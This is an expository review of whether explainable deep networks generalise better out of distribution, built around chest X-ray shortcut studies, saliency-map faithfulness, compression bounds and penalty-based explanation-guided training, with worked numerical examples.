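# Explainability and generalisation in deep networks: does a model that explains itself generalise better?

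## What it means for a network to explain itself and to generalise

A deep neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numerical weights. Training adjusts these weights until the outputs fit a set of examples, so nobody writes the rule that the finished network follows, and people can't simply work it out by looking at the weights. Explainability research tries to state, in a form that a person can check, what the outputs depend on. Generalisation is the ability to perform well on data that was not used in training. Many researchers expect explainability and generalisation to go together, since a network that relies on the evidence an expert would use should keep working when circumstances change. This expectation needs to be tested empirically, and both terms have several meanings.

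### A classifier that recognised the hospital

In *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai and Indiana University. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of scans from Mount Sinai, 1.2% from NIH and 1.0% from Indiana. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a network gives a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

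A network trained on pooled scans from Mount Sinai and NIH scored 0.931 on new scans from the same two systems, but only 0.815 on scans from Indiana. Even the first figure overstates its skill at detecting pneumonia. The network scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai's scans alone and 0.733 on NIH's alone, so much of its apparent skill came from telling the hospitals apart. A rule that ignores the image and ranks every scan by its hospital's pneumonia rate scores 0.861 on the pooled data. A second network, trained only to identify the hospital, did so correctly for more than 99.9% of the scans from NIH and from Mount Sinai. One of its cues was a small metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left and right.

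Hospitals differ in more than their pneumonia rates, so Zech and colleagues isolated the effect of the rates by building training sets with an overall rate of 5% and varying only how the cases were split between the two hospitals. When the rates were equal, the network scored 0.739 on new scans from the training hospitals and 0.732 on scans from Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 on new scans from those hospitals and 0.641 on scans from Indiana. The Indiana scores are imprecise because there were only 39 cases of pneumonia there, but the gap appeared in all four unbalanced versions.

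New scans from Mount Sinai and NIH are in-distribution (ID) data because they come from the same sources as the training data and have the same statistical patterns. The Indiana scans are out-of-distribution (OOD) data because their patterns differ. The hospital's identity is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in general.

In-distribution tests cannot expose a shortcut, however large they are. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a small network that sorts pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. Moons are also smaller. Rules based on shape, the number of white pixels or location therefore all succeed on in-distribution data. The network learned the location rule,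 and its accuracy fell to chance once the objects moved. The preference for shape comes from the people who set the task, not from the training pictures. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, conclude that two models can behave identically while relying on very different internal mechanisms, and that a trustworthy explanation could tell them apart before the failure occurs.

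### How the data can change

"Out of distribution" only says that something has changed. For the X-ray classifier at least three changes matter.

The most severe shift between training and test data reverses a correlation. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, combined scans from NIH and a Spanish collection, PadChest, to train a classifier to detect an enlarged heart. In the training set, 90% of the sick patients came from PadChest, while in the test set 90% came from NIH. Both sets were balanced by site and by label, so a classifier that recognised only the site would be 90% accurate in training but 10% accurate in testing.

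Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, call this correlation shift and give it a formula. For a feature with separate values z (here the site), labels y, training probabilities p and test probabilities q, it reads:

D_cor = ½ Σ_z √(p(z)·q(z)) · Σ_y |p(y|z) − q(y|z)|

Each site supplies half the scans in each set, so the square root is 0.5. At each site, the shares of sick and healthy patients each change by 0.8, so the inner sum is 1.6. The result is ½ × (0.5 × 1.6 + 0.5 × 1.6) = 0.8, on a scale from 0 to 1.

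If a third hospital instead uses a token that the network has never seen, there is no learned correlation to reverse, and the network's response to the token is unpredictable. Ye and colleagues call this diversity shift and measure it as half the summed difference |p(z) − q(z)| over the feature values that occur in only one of the two sets. Testing entirely at the third hospital would give a diversity shift of 1 and a correlation shift of 0. Data from real hospitals usually show some of both shifts. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of ten realistic shifts, includes a task of this type, in which a network learns to find tumours on tissue slides from some hospitals and is then tested on slides from another.

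Performance does not always fall at a new site. Zech and colleagues found a significant drop in three of five comparisons. In *CheXternal* (2021), eight classifiers trained on scans from Stanford matched or outperformed radiologists on 420 scans from another institution, though the comparison was with radiologists rather than with the classifiers' own results at Stanford. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested an NIH-trained network on data from two hospitals in Hanoi, and its average AUC over ten findings rose from 0.829 to 0.893. This was probably because five radiologists had agreed on the Hanoi labels, whereas software had extracted the NIH labels from written reports. An OOD score therefore depends on the quality of the test as well as the quality of the network.

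Third, the style of the images can change while the patients and their diseases stay the same. For example, a doctor may photograph an X-ray with a phone. At Mount Sinai, the emergency department's scanners stored images with inverted colours, so air appeared white. *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (2021) distinguishes between attributes absent from the training data and attributes that were only rare in it.

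These distinctions affect any claim that one network "generalises better" than another. Ye and colleagues compared ordinary training with a range of algorithms designed for OOD data, and found that most of the algorithms beat ordinary training on no more than one of their two kinds of shift. Koh and colleagues also describe models that withstand corrupted images but still fail on a different dataset.

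DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found that their classifiers lost half of their predictive performance in new hospitals, but that some shortcuts still worked there. For instance, the classifiers used the patient's position in the image, which correlated with the diagnosis in both datasets. Good out-of-distribution (OOD) performance is therefore weaker evidence of sound reasoning than poor OOD performance is of a shortcut.

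### Four senses of "explains itself"

Most of the literature on images deals with attributions, which are scores, computed after training, for how much each part of the input contributed to the output. Drawn over an image, they form a saliency map. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, derive the simplest version from a linear model. If the score for "pneumonia" is a weighted sum of pixel values, the size of each weight measures its pixel's importance. A deep network is far from linear, but near any given image a linear function approximates it. The weights of that function are the gradient, the derivatives of the score with respect to the pixels, and one backward pass computes them all. The map shows their absolute values. A popular alternative, Grad-CAM, works on a late layer of the network. It weights each of the layer's feature maps by its average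 gradient, adds them up and keeps the positive part, which gives a coarser but less noisy picture (*Introduction to Computer Vision*, 2026).

A gradient map can miss the pixel that most affects a model's score, as an example with two pixels shows. Let L be the brightness of a lung pixel, T that of a token pixel, and let the score be 0.2L + min(1, 2T). With L = 0.5 and T = 0.2, the score is 0.5 and the gradient is 0.2 for the lung and 2 for the token, so the map correctly marks the token. If T rises to 0.9, the token's term reaches its ceiling of 1. A small change in T then has no effect on the score, so the token's gradient is 0 and the map marks only the lung. Yet erasing the token would cut the score from 1.1 to 0.1, while erasing the lung would cut it only to 1.0.

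Other networks are interpretable by design, which means that the computation itself is meant to be readable. In a concept bottleneck, for example, the network first estimates concepts that experts have named (such as "cloudy area in the lower lung") and then derives the diagnosis from these alone. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn that a claim of inherent interpretability needs testing like any other. In the X-ray case, the unit labelled "cloudy area" might itself respond to the token.

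A language model, or a system that combines images and text, can also explain its answer in words. In this approach, called self-rationalisation, the system gives its answer together with a sentence such as "opacity in the right lung suggests pneumonia". Jacovi and Goldberg note that a system that learned to write such sentences from human examples has learned what convincing explanations look like, but its explanations don't necessarily describe how it reached its answers.

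Finally, researchers can try to recover the mechanism from the network's internals. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) reports a test of how a general-purpose model separated normal from abnormal chest X-rays. One of the internal concepts that mattered most was "wiring", which was active on images with pacemaker wires and heart-monitor leads, signs that a doctor already thought the patient was ill. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) attached 17 small classifiers to successive layers of a medical model's image encoder. On scans for a collapsed lung, patterns consistent with reliance on chest drains emerged only in the later layers. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the drain labels were unreliable. Of five images the team inspected, three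 were labelled "no drain" but showed one.

Strictly speaking, a network explains itself only if it is interpretable by design or writes out its reasons. Attributions and recovered mechanisms are explanations that people extract from a network, which may not have been built to provide them.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation can be good in two unrelated ways. Jacovi and Goldberg define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the process behind the model's output. In experiments, plausibility usually means agreement with a rationale, which is the parts of the input that a person has marked as justifying the label. On an X-ray, this may be an outline of the diseased area.

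If a classifier relies on the metal token, a saliency map that highlights the token is faithful but implausible, since no radiologist diagnoses pneumonia from a piece of metal. A map that highlights the same patient's lungs is plausible but unfaithful, as with the brighter token in the toy case. The faithful map is more useful, even though the classifier is bad. Faithfulness is a property of the explanation and does not make the network any better.

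The usual measure of plausibility is intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of pixels in both the map and the human mask divided by the number in either. A saliency map gives every pixel a value, so it first needs a cut-off. Viviano and colleagues keep as many of the highest-scoring pixels as the mask contains. Suppose the mask covers 40 pixels of a 100-pixel image, and 30 of the map's top 40 fall inside it. The intersection is 30, the union is 40 + 40 − 30 = 50, and the IoU is 0.6. If only 20 fall inside, the IoU is 20/60, or 0.33. A random map would place about 16 pixels inside this mask and score 0.25, so an IoU is hard to interpret without knowing the size of the mask.

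Comparing an explanation with a human mask cannot establish that the explanation is faithful, because that requires an intervention. A common test erases the parts of the input that the explanation ranks highest and checks whether the output changes. DeGrave and colleagues swapped left-right markers between COVID-positive and COVID-negative scans, because their saliency maps had highlighted those markers. The predicted odds of disease moved with the marker, and changed significantly more than when they swapped random patches of the same size.

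Faithfulness also comes in degrees. When Zech and colleagues divided each NIH scan into 49 regions, about 36 regions on average were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. A map that showed just the token would be only partly faithful, because it would leave out the other cues.

Plausibility and faithfulness may still be correlated in practice. In *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024), language models that wrote more plausible explanations also tended to write more faithful ones, although the study covered few models.

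### Three testable questions

The question of whether explainable networks generalise better can now be split into three, each of which calls for a different experiment.

1. Do the two properties go together across models? One takes many trained networks, scores the explanations and the OOD performance of each, and looks for a correlation.
2. Does training for explanation cause better OOD performance? One trains two networks that differ only in whether the training includes explanations or rationales, and compares them on OOD data.
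3. Can explanations predict OOD performance? One leaves the network as it is, examines its explanations, and forecasts how it will do elsewhere, either overall or on individual inputs.

A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the others. Explainability and OOD performance could be correlated because better training data improves both, in which case training for explanation would not itself improve OOD performance. Conversely, training with rationales can help performance without improving the explanations. Viviano and colleagues found that human masks improved OOD performance, but they found no reliable link between those gains and better saliency maps. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) ran experiments with artificial shortcuts and found that the training method that most improved robustness was not the one that most improved plausibility.

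An explanation can help predict how well a network will generalise without making it generalise better. A map that marks the token is a sound reason to expect the network to do worse at another hospital, but computing the map doesn't change the network. Training against such maps may even make them useless as a warning, if the network learns to produce lung-centred maps while still using the token.

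A plausible attribution map on a single X-ray does not mean that the diagnosis is correct. Chapagai and colleagues examined 303,768 decisions for each of two networks and tested whether the concentration of attribution on the chest could help detect errors at new hospitals. Adding this measure to the network's confidence improved the AUC for detecting errors by at most 0.011. For one network, diagnoses with more plausible maps were slightly more likely to be wrong at the training hospital, after accounting for confidence, but more likely to be right in Hanoi.

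## Arguments for and against a link

There are three arguments for expecting explainable networks to generalise better, and three against. Most of them combine a sound observation with a premise that holds only in some settings.

### Seeing which evidence a network uses

*Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks* (Singh, Ha and Yu, 2021) names biased datasets and overfitting as causes of the spurious correlations that deep networks learn. A network that relies on these correlations should do worse on out-of-distribution data, so if explanations reveal that reliance, developers can discard or retrain the network.

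Each step of the argument has exceptions. DeGrave and colleagues found shortcuts that still worked at new hospitals, and a network that looks only at the lungs may still fail on scans with inverted colours. An explanation must also be faithful to the network to reveal a shortcut.

People must also be able to use the explanation. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, 11 people saw explanations from two networks, one intact and one with some of its weights randomised, and tried to pick the more accurate network. Each network got some of the examples right that the other got wrong, so participants could not just choose whichever was correct on the example in front of them. On photographs, they beat chance only with a method that scores nested groups of pixels. With two common methods that score inputs one at a time, they did no better than chance on photographs or film reviews. Randomised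 weights are also a cruder fault than a shortcut, which may produce tidy and convincing explanations.

### Short descriptions generalise

An explanation replaces millions of weights with something shorter, and learning theory favours short rules. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, and Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, state a version of Occam's razor as a bound. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training data,

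error on new data ≤ training error + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n))

Here n is the number of training examples and K is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that reproduces the network's rule. The programming language must be fixed in advance, and no complete program in it may be the beginning of another.

The proof starts with a single rule chosen before anyone sees the data. The probability that its true error exceeds its training error by more than t is at most e^(−2nt²). But the rule that training produces depends on the data, so the bound must hold for every possible rule at once. The proof divides the permitted probability of failure, δ, among the rules, giving a rule of length K the share δ·2^(−K). Because no program is the beginning of another, these shares add up to at most δ. Setting e^(−2nt²) equal to δ·2^(−K) and solving for t gives the square root in the bound.

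If n = 50,000 and δ = 0.05, ln(1/δ) is about 3. If K is 1,000 bits, K ln 2 is 693, and the square root of 696/100,000 is 0.083. A rule with a training error of 2% then has an error of at most 10.3% on new data, with 95% confidence. If K is 1,000,000 bits, the square root is 2.63, so the bound is 263 percentage points above the training error, which is uninformative because an error can't exceed 100%. With these values of n and δ, the bound reaches 100% at about 144,000 bits, or 18 kilobytes, even for a rule that makes no training errors.

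Nobody can compute K exactly, but the size of any compressed file that reproduces the network gives an upper limit, after a small correction. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, made such files very small by training the weights only along a limited number of random directions, rounding the resulting coordinates to a few values and compressing the list. A classifier of handwritten digits took 0.38 kilobytes, and a bound related to the one above, but tighter, limited its error to 11.6%. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the limit on error was 58.2%. When they shuffled the CIFAR-10 labels, so that there was nothing to learn, the limit was 100% however they set the compression.

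The bound is useful only if some short rule fits the data. Goldblum and colleagues argue that such a rule usually exists for real datasets and that neural networks tend to find it. They converted tables of data, such as records of flight delays and advertisement clicks, into images and gave them to networks designed for photographs. Even then, the bounds accounted for most of the networks' performance.

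The main difficulty with applying the bound here is that it assumes in-distribution data. In the reversed data of Viviano and colleagues, the site-only rule is wrong on 10% of the training scans and 90% of the test scans. If the rule takes 1,000 bits to describe and there are 50,000 training scans, the bound limits its error to 18.3% on new scans with the same mix of patients as the training set. This limit is correct, but it gives no information about the test set, where the mix is different.

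A short description of a network also does not have to be understandable. The 0.38-kilobyte file lists coordinates along random directions, and a person could read all of it without learning how the network recognises a 7. Proofs of accuracy that start from a recovered mechanism are an attempt to connect brevity with understanding, whereas compression requires only brevity.

Researchers also dispute how much compression explains about ordinary networks. Wilson cites a much better limit of 16.6% for CIFAR-10, which Lotfi and colleagues obtained by first training a network on part of the data and then counting only the bits needed to adjust it. They warn that such a bound leaves the initial learning unexplained. *Position* (2025), a critique of generalisation measures, objects that compression bounds may measure the quality of the compression scheme rather than the reason the original network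 generalises. The complexity term barely changed as the training set grew, although more data should make learning easier. Lotfi and colleagues claim only that compressible networks generalise, not that all networks that generalise are compressible.

### People who explain things to themselves

In humans, explaining improves generalisation. Williams and Lombrozo (2013) cite evidence, including 1994 experiments by Chi and colleagues, that students learn more and are better at applying what they learn to new problems when a teacher or experimenter prompts them to explain why a fact is true or a solution is correct.

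Williams and Lombrozo (2010), in *The Role of Explanation in Discovery and Generalization*, propose that explaining helps people generalise because explaining something means showing how it fits a wider pattern, which leads people to look for such patterns. In three experiments, they taught people artificial categories, such as types of robot. Prompting people to explain why an item belonged to its category made them more likely to discover the broad rule behind the categories.

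The same habit can also hinder learning. In later experiments with their colleague Rehder, the two psychologists found that explaining made learning harder when the pattern had exceptions, because learners kept looking for a broad rule. Many shortcuts are broad rules with exceptions, such as "patients from PadChest are sick" in the training data of Viviano and colleagues. A learner that prefers broad rules might settle on that one sooner.

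The analogy also covers only some kinds of explanation. A student's explanation is part of the learning, whereas a saliency map is made after the network has been trained. The human evidence is therefore only a reason to try training networks or agents to give explanations.

### A shortcut can have a perfect explanation

*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev et al., 2020) describes an imaginary bank that decides on loans with a weighted sum. Gender, coded as 1 for men and −1 for women, has a weight of 0.9, and income has a weight of 0.1. Anyone can read this model, and its gradient map, which is just the two weights, is completely faithful, but the rule is still bad. If explainability means only that people can see how a model works, it gives no assurance that the model uses the right evidence.

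A preference for simple, explainable models could even favour shortcuts wherever the training data contain them, because a shortcut can be easier to describe than the intended rule. "The scan has Mount Sinai's metal token" takes one line, while a description that separates pneumonia from other cloudy areas in the lung would take many. In the task of Geirhos and colleagues, the corner where an object appears is easier to describe than the shape of a star or a moon. By the logic of the Occam bound, the shorter rule also has the stronger guarantee on ID data.

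Not every shortcut is simple, however. In the scans that Zech and colleagues studied, the token was only one of many cues to the hospital. A shortcut that is easy to explain is also easy to catch. An expert who reads the bank's two weights can reject the model before it decides on any loans. This objection is therefore a reason not to expect explainable networks to generalise better on their own, but explanations are still useful as a warning. It also suggests that plausibility matters more for generalisation than how easy a model is to explain.

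### Maps can change while predictions stay the same

If an explanation reflects how a network will behave, two networks that behave identically should have the same explanation. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, show that this fails for a common type of saliency map. A classifier computes a raw score f_i(x), called a logit, for each class i. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

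p_i = e^(f_i) / Σ_j e^(f_j)

Now add the same function g(x) to every logit. The numerator and each term of the sum are multiplied by e^g, which cancels:

e^(f_i + g) / Σ_j e^(f_j + g) = e^g · e^(f_i) / (e^g · Σ_j e^(f_j)) = p_i

Adding the same function g(x) to every logit f_i(x) of a softmax classifier doesn't change its predicted probabilities for any input, so its accuracy stays the same on any dataset, in-distribution or out-of-distribution. But the gradient of each logit changes from ∇f_i to ∇f_i + ∇g. Since g can be any smooth function, a saliency map computed from that gradient can show almost anything.

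A two-pixel example shows the effect. Suppose the logit for "pneumonia" is 3T and the logit for "healthy" is 0, where L and T are again the brightness of the lung and token pixels. The gradient of the pneumonia logit is 0 for the lung and 3 for the token, so the map correctly marks the token. Adding g = 3L − 3T to both logits changes them to 3L and 3L − 3T, and the map now marks only the lung. But the difference between the logits is still 3T, so both versions depend entirely on the token and give pneumonia the same probability, which is 82% at T = 0.5.

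Computing the map from the probabilities instead of the logits fixes this particular problem. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) reports that in VGG19, a standard image classifier, the alteration strongly distorted the maps computed from logits but left those computed from probabilities unchanged. But Srinivas and Fleuret add that gradients of the training loss, which depends on the probabilities, can also differ widely between models whose losses are nearly equal.

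Other teams trained networks to display false maps. In *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) fine-tuned three classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. To the usual loss they added a penalty on the squared difference between the network's saliency map and a chosen mask, such as a frame around the edge of the picture. In ResNet50, this moved the Grad-CAM map to the frame on 97.3% of 10,000 test photographs, while accuracy fell only from 76.1% to 74.2%. In another version, they swapped the maps for "elephant" and "fire engine" on most of a set of composite pictures, with an accuracy of 75.9%. The swap almost always failed on DenseNet121, another of the three classifiers.

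Heo and colleagues also checked whether manipulation had changed which parts of a picture the network relied on. When they disturbed parts of each picture in the order given by the original map, the manipulated network's predictions worsened about as much as the original network's. Following the new map's order worsened the manipulated network's predictions less than following a random order. Theманipulated network therefore still relied on much the same parts of the picture, and its new map was unfaithful.

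This result matters for explanation-guided training, which uses human rationales or explanations as well as labels. One form penalises the difference between a network's map and a mask, as Heo and colleagues did, but uses an expert's outline of the relevant area as the mask. A network can satisfy that penalty by changing the map while still using the shortcut. A second attribution method may reveal the change. When Heo and colleagues moved ResNet50's Grad-CAM maps to the frame, the manipulation succeeded on only 0.8% of pictures when measured with another method, layer-wise relevance propagation. This check is unreliable, though, because manipulating the layer-wise relevance propagation maps often changed the Grad-CAM maps as well.

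Anders and colleagues explain why a network's gradient map can vary so much without changing its outputs on real images. Real images make up a small part of all possible arrangements of pixels. Training fixes how the output changes between one realistic image and another, but it hardly constrains how the output changes in the many directions that lead away from realistic images, and the gradient includes those directions too. They proved that, for any classifier, another exists that gives the same outputs on all realistic data and has a gradient map close to any chosen target. They also retrained networks to show the number 42 as the map for every image, and accuracy changed by about 0.2%.

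Their bank example shows how such a change can affect generalisation. Suppose everyone pays 40% of income in tax. The bank adds tax as an input and adds 1,000 × (0.4 × income − tax) to its score. The extra term is zero for every applicant, so no decision changes, but the weights are now 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for tax, which makes gender seem not to matter. Then the tax rate rises to 41%. For a man with an income of 1 in the bank's scaled units, the extra term becomes −10, and his probability of approval falls from 73% to about 0.01%. The new tax rate would not have affected the original model's output. Two models with equal ID accuracy and different maps may therefore generalise very differently, whereas in the softmax case they behave identically everywhere.

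Explanations can also be manipulated by altering the image, without changing the network. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) searched for barely visible changes to a photograph that would give it the attribution map of a different photograph. They tried 100 images for each of six attribution methods, and the predicted class never changed.

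Harmless choices can also change explanations, so the problem is not limited to experiments in which researchers set out to deceive. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compares two networks that make identical predictions, one for images whose pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the other for the same images with values from −1 to 0. Plain gradients gave the same explanation for both networks, but several methods that multiply the gradient by the input did not. *Data geometry preserves prediction but reshapes explanation* (2026) reports that explanations can also depend on how the modeller measures distance between data points, even when performance is similar.

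Srinivas and Fleuret asked why the gradient maps of ordinary networks look sensible. They hypothesised that the logits also contain a rough model of what images of each class look like, and that the maps reflect this model rather than the evidence for the decision. When they trained a network to improve this model, its maps became clearer and did better in tests, but accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, fell from 78.0% to 72.2%. Better maps therefore did not require better predictions, although accuracy fell less in other settings.

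### Useful features may have no name

People can describe a network's evidence only if they have words for it, but training rewards a network for using any feature that predicts the label, including features people have never noticed. If some of these unnamed features also predict the label in new settings, a network restricted to named concepts will lose useful evidence.

Many internal features are probably hard to name. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, 2026) describes how networks store more concepts than they have neurons, so a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder can separate some of these concepts. It is a second network that re-expresses the first network's activity as a larger set of features, with only a few active at once. But the concept a researcher is looking for may not be among those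 features.

This shows that features are difficult to name, but not that some of them can't be named. People may also come to understand an unfamiliar feature by looking at examples of it, and then name it. The argument also depends on unnamed features continuing to work on out-of-distribution data. The difficulty of naming them is not evidence of this, because an unnamed feature could just as well be a subtle trace left by the scanner.

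### What each argument predicts

The six arguments lead to different expectations about experiments.

| Argument | What an experiment should find |
|---|---|
| Explanations show which evidence a network uses | Networks whose faithful explanations point to the right evidence lose less accuracy on OOD data, especially when a correlation reverses. People who see the explanations choose better networks than people who see only ID accuracy. |
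| Short descriptions generalise | Networks that compress well, and fit their training data, have low error on new ID data. The bound predicts nothing about OOD data. |
| Explaining helps people learn | Training a network to explain helps when one broad rule covers the data and can hurt when the rule has exceptions. Explaining a finished network has no effect on its performance. |
| Shortcuts can have perfect explanations | Ease of explanation does not predict OOD performance, and where the training data contain a simple shortcut, the most easily explained networks may do worst. |
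| Maps can change while predictions stay the same | Training on saliency maps can make them more plausible with no gain on OOD data. Erasing parts of the input then shows that the network still uses the old evidence. |
| Useful features may have no name | Restricting a network to named concepts lowers its ID accuracy. It lowers OOD accuracy only if the lost features still work there, and raises it if they were shortcuts. |

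## Penalising image classifiers for looking at the wrong pixels

If an attribution map shows that a network relies on the wrong part of an image, one remedy is to penalise that reliance during training. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) added such a penalty to the loss, the quantity that training minimises. Much of the later work on explanation-guided training for images modifies its formula. The penalty works well on artificial shortcuts, but the gains on medical images are smaller and often come without better maps.

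### The loss, term by term

For each training image, a person marks the pixels that should not matter. The mask A_nd is 1 if pixel d of image n is irrelevant and 0 otherwise. If ŷ_nk is the predicted probability that image n belongs to class k, and θ stands for the network's weights, the loss is:

loss = −Σ_n log ŷ_n,correct + λ₁ Σ_n Σ_d (A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σ_k log ŷ_nk)² + λ₂ Σ_i θ_i²

The left-hand term is the ordinary label loss, which falls as the probability of the correct class rises. The middle term is the explanation penalty. It sums the log-probabilities of all the classes, takes the gradient of that sum with respect to each pixel, keeps only the gradients at pixels the mask marks as irrelevant, and squares them. The right-hand term is weight decay, a standard way to keep the weights small.

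The penalty shrinks gradients on irrelevant pixels and doesn't constrain gradients on relevant ones. Ross and colleagues considered rewarding large gradients there, but those gradients should often be small when the network is confident, and nobody knows in advance how large they should be.

### A worked example with two features

Suppose the label y is +1 or −1. A core feature x_c equals y in 90% of cases, in training and in testing. A shortcut x_s equals y in every training example and −y in every test example. The model computes f = w_c·x_c + w_s·x_s and predicts the sign of f. The gradient of f with respect to the shortcut is simply w_s, so the penalty is λw_s². With squared error as the label loss, which makes the solution exact, training minimises the average of

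(y − f)² + λw_s²

In the training data, the average of x_c·y is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and the average of x_c·x_s is also 0.8 because x_s equals y. Setting the derivatives with respect to the two weights to zero gives w_c = 0.8(1 − w_s) and (1 + λ)w_s = 1 − 0.8w_c. The solution is:

w_s = 0.36 / (0.36 + λ)  and  w_c = 0.8λ / (0.36 + λ)

| λ | Shortcut weight w_s | Core weight w_c | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
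|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.29 | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.59 | 90% | 90% |

The feature with the larger weight decides every prediction. The shortcut's weight shrinks steadily as λ grows, but test accuracy stays at 0% until λ passes 0.45, where the two weights are equal, and then jumps to 90%.

Accuracy on ID data, by contrast, falls from 100% to 90%. A developer who chose λ by accuracy on held-out ID data would keep it below 0.45, and the model would get every OOD case wrong. Ross and colleagues warn about this problem and recommend raising λ₁ until the label loss and the explanation penalty are about the same size.

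Weight decay alone would not help here. If the penalty is λ(w_c² + w_s²), the solution satisfies w_s − w_c = 0.2/(0.2 + λ), which is positive for every λ, so the shortcut has the larger weight however strong the penalty is. In this example, the gain depends on someone having identified the shortcut.

### First results

Ross and colleagues tested the loss on Decoy MNIST, which consists of handwritten digits with a small grey square in a random corner of each image. The shade of the square indicates the digit in the training images but is random in the test images. An ordinary network scored 55% on the test images, while the same design scored 96% on unaltered digits. Penalising gradients inside the squares brought accuracy back up to 96%. In another test, they joined measurements of iris flowers to measurements of breast tumours, so that either set could predict the label. Accuracy fell from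 92% to 81% when they removed the flower measurements from the test data. When they trained the model with a penalty on those measurements, removing them made almost no difference.

The method needed masks for only some of the training examples. On small coloured images that either of two rules could classify, annotating about 5% of the training set was enough to switch the network from one rule to the other. Fifty annotated images were enough when every training batch included some of them.

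In each of these tests, the researchers knew what the shortcut was, and it occupied separate pixels or columns. Ross and colleagues also note that a mask covering the whole image can improve generalisation by making the network less sensitive to every input. Later studies therefore compare human masks with random ones.

### Other measures of reliance

In *GradMask*, Simpson, Dutil and colleagues (2019) penalise the gradient of the difference between the "diseased" and "healthy" logits with respect to pixels outside the lesion's outline. They leave changes that raise both logits equally unpenalised because these don't affect the diagnosis. Using the difference also prevents the network from lowering the penalty by adding the same function to both logits.

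Ross and colleagues' loss also avoids the loophole, because it uses probabilities. But when there are only two classes, the penalty is zero if the probability of disease, p, is 0.5, however much the network relies on the wrong pixels. This is because the gradient of log p + log(1 − p) is (1 − 2p) times the gradient of the logit difference.

GradMask's gains were modest. With 64 to 128 training images and 20 random seeds, the average AUC rose from 0.809 to 0.836 on liver scans, from 0.776 to 0.783 on pancreas scans and from 0.864 to 0.877 on heart scans. On brain tumours it fell from 0.826 to 0.798. Only the brain tumour change exceeded the larger of its two standard deviations across seeds, and the margin was small.

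Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, replaced the gradient with contextual decomposition. This method follows a chosen group of pixels through the network and splits the activity at each layer into β, which comes from the group, and γ, which comes from everything else. Under the rules given by Singh and colleagues, a layer of weights multiplies β and γ separately and divides its constant term between them in proportion to their size. At a ReLU, which turns negative values into zero, the new β is ReLU(β) and the new γ is ReLU(β + γ) − ReLU(β). The β that reaches the output is the group's score, and the loss penalises that score's distance from a target, which is zero for a shortcut.

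Scoring a patch's contribution can detect reliance that the gradient does not show. Suppose a coloured patch contributes β = 2 to a unit and the rest of the image contributes γ = −3. The total is −1, so the ReLU outputs zero. A small change to the patch has no effect, so the gradient is also zero, but the patch's score is still 2. On another image, where the patch still contributes 2 but the rest contributes +1, the patch would raise the unit's output from 1 to 3.

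Rieger and colleagues tried the method on skin images in which about half of the benign lesions, and none of the malignant ones, appear beside a coloured patch. Software located the patches by their colour, so nobody had to draw masks. On test images without patches, the AUC was 0.87 for an ordinary network and 0.89 with the penalty. Leaving the patched images out of the training set gave 0.88, only 0.01 less than the penalty. Training with the loss of Ross and colleagues gave 0.75, but memory limits forced small batches and prevented a proper search for its best settings.

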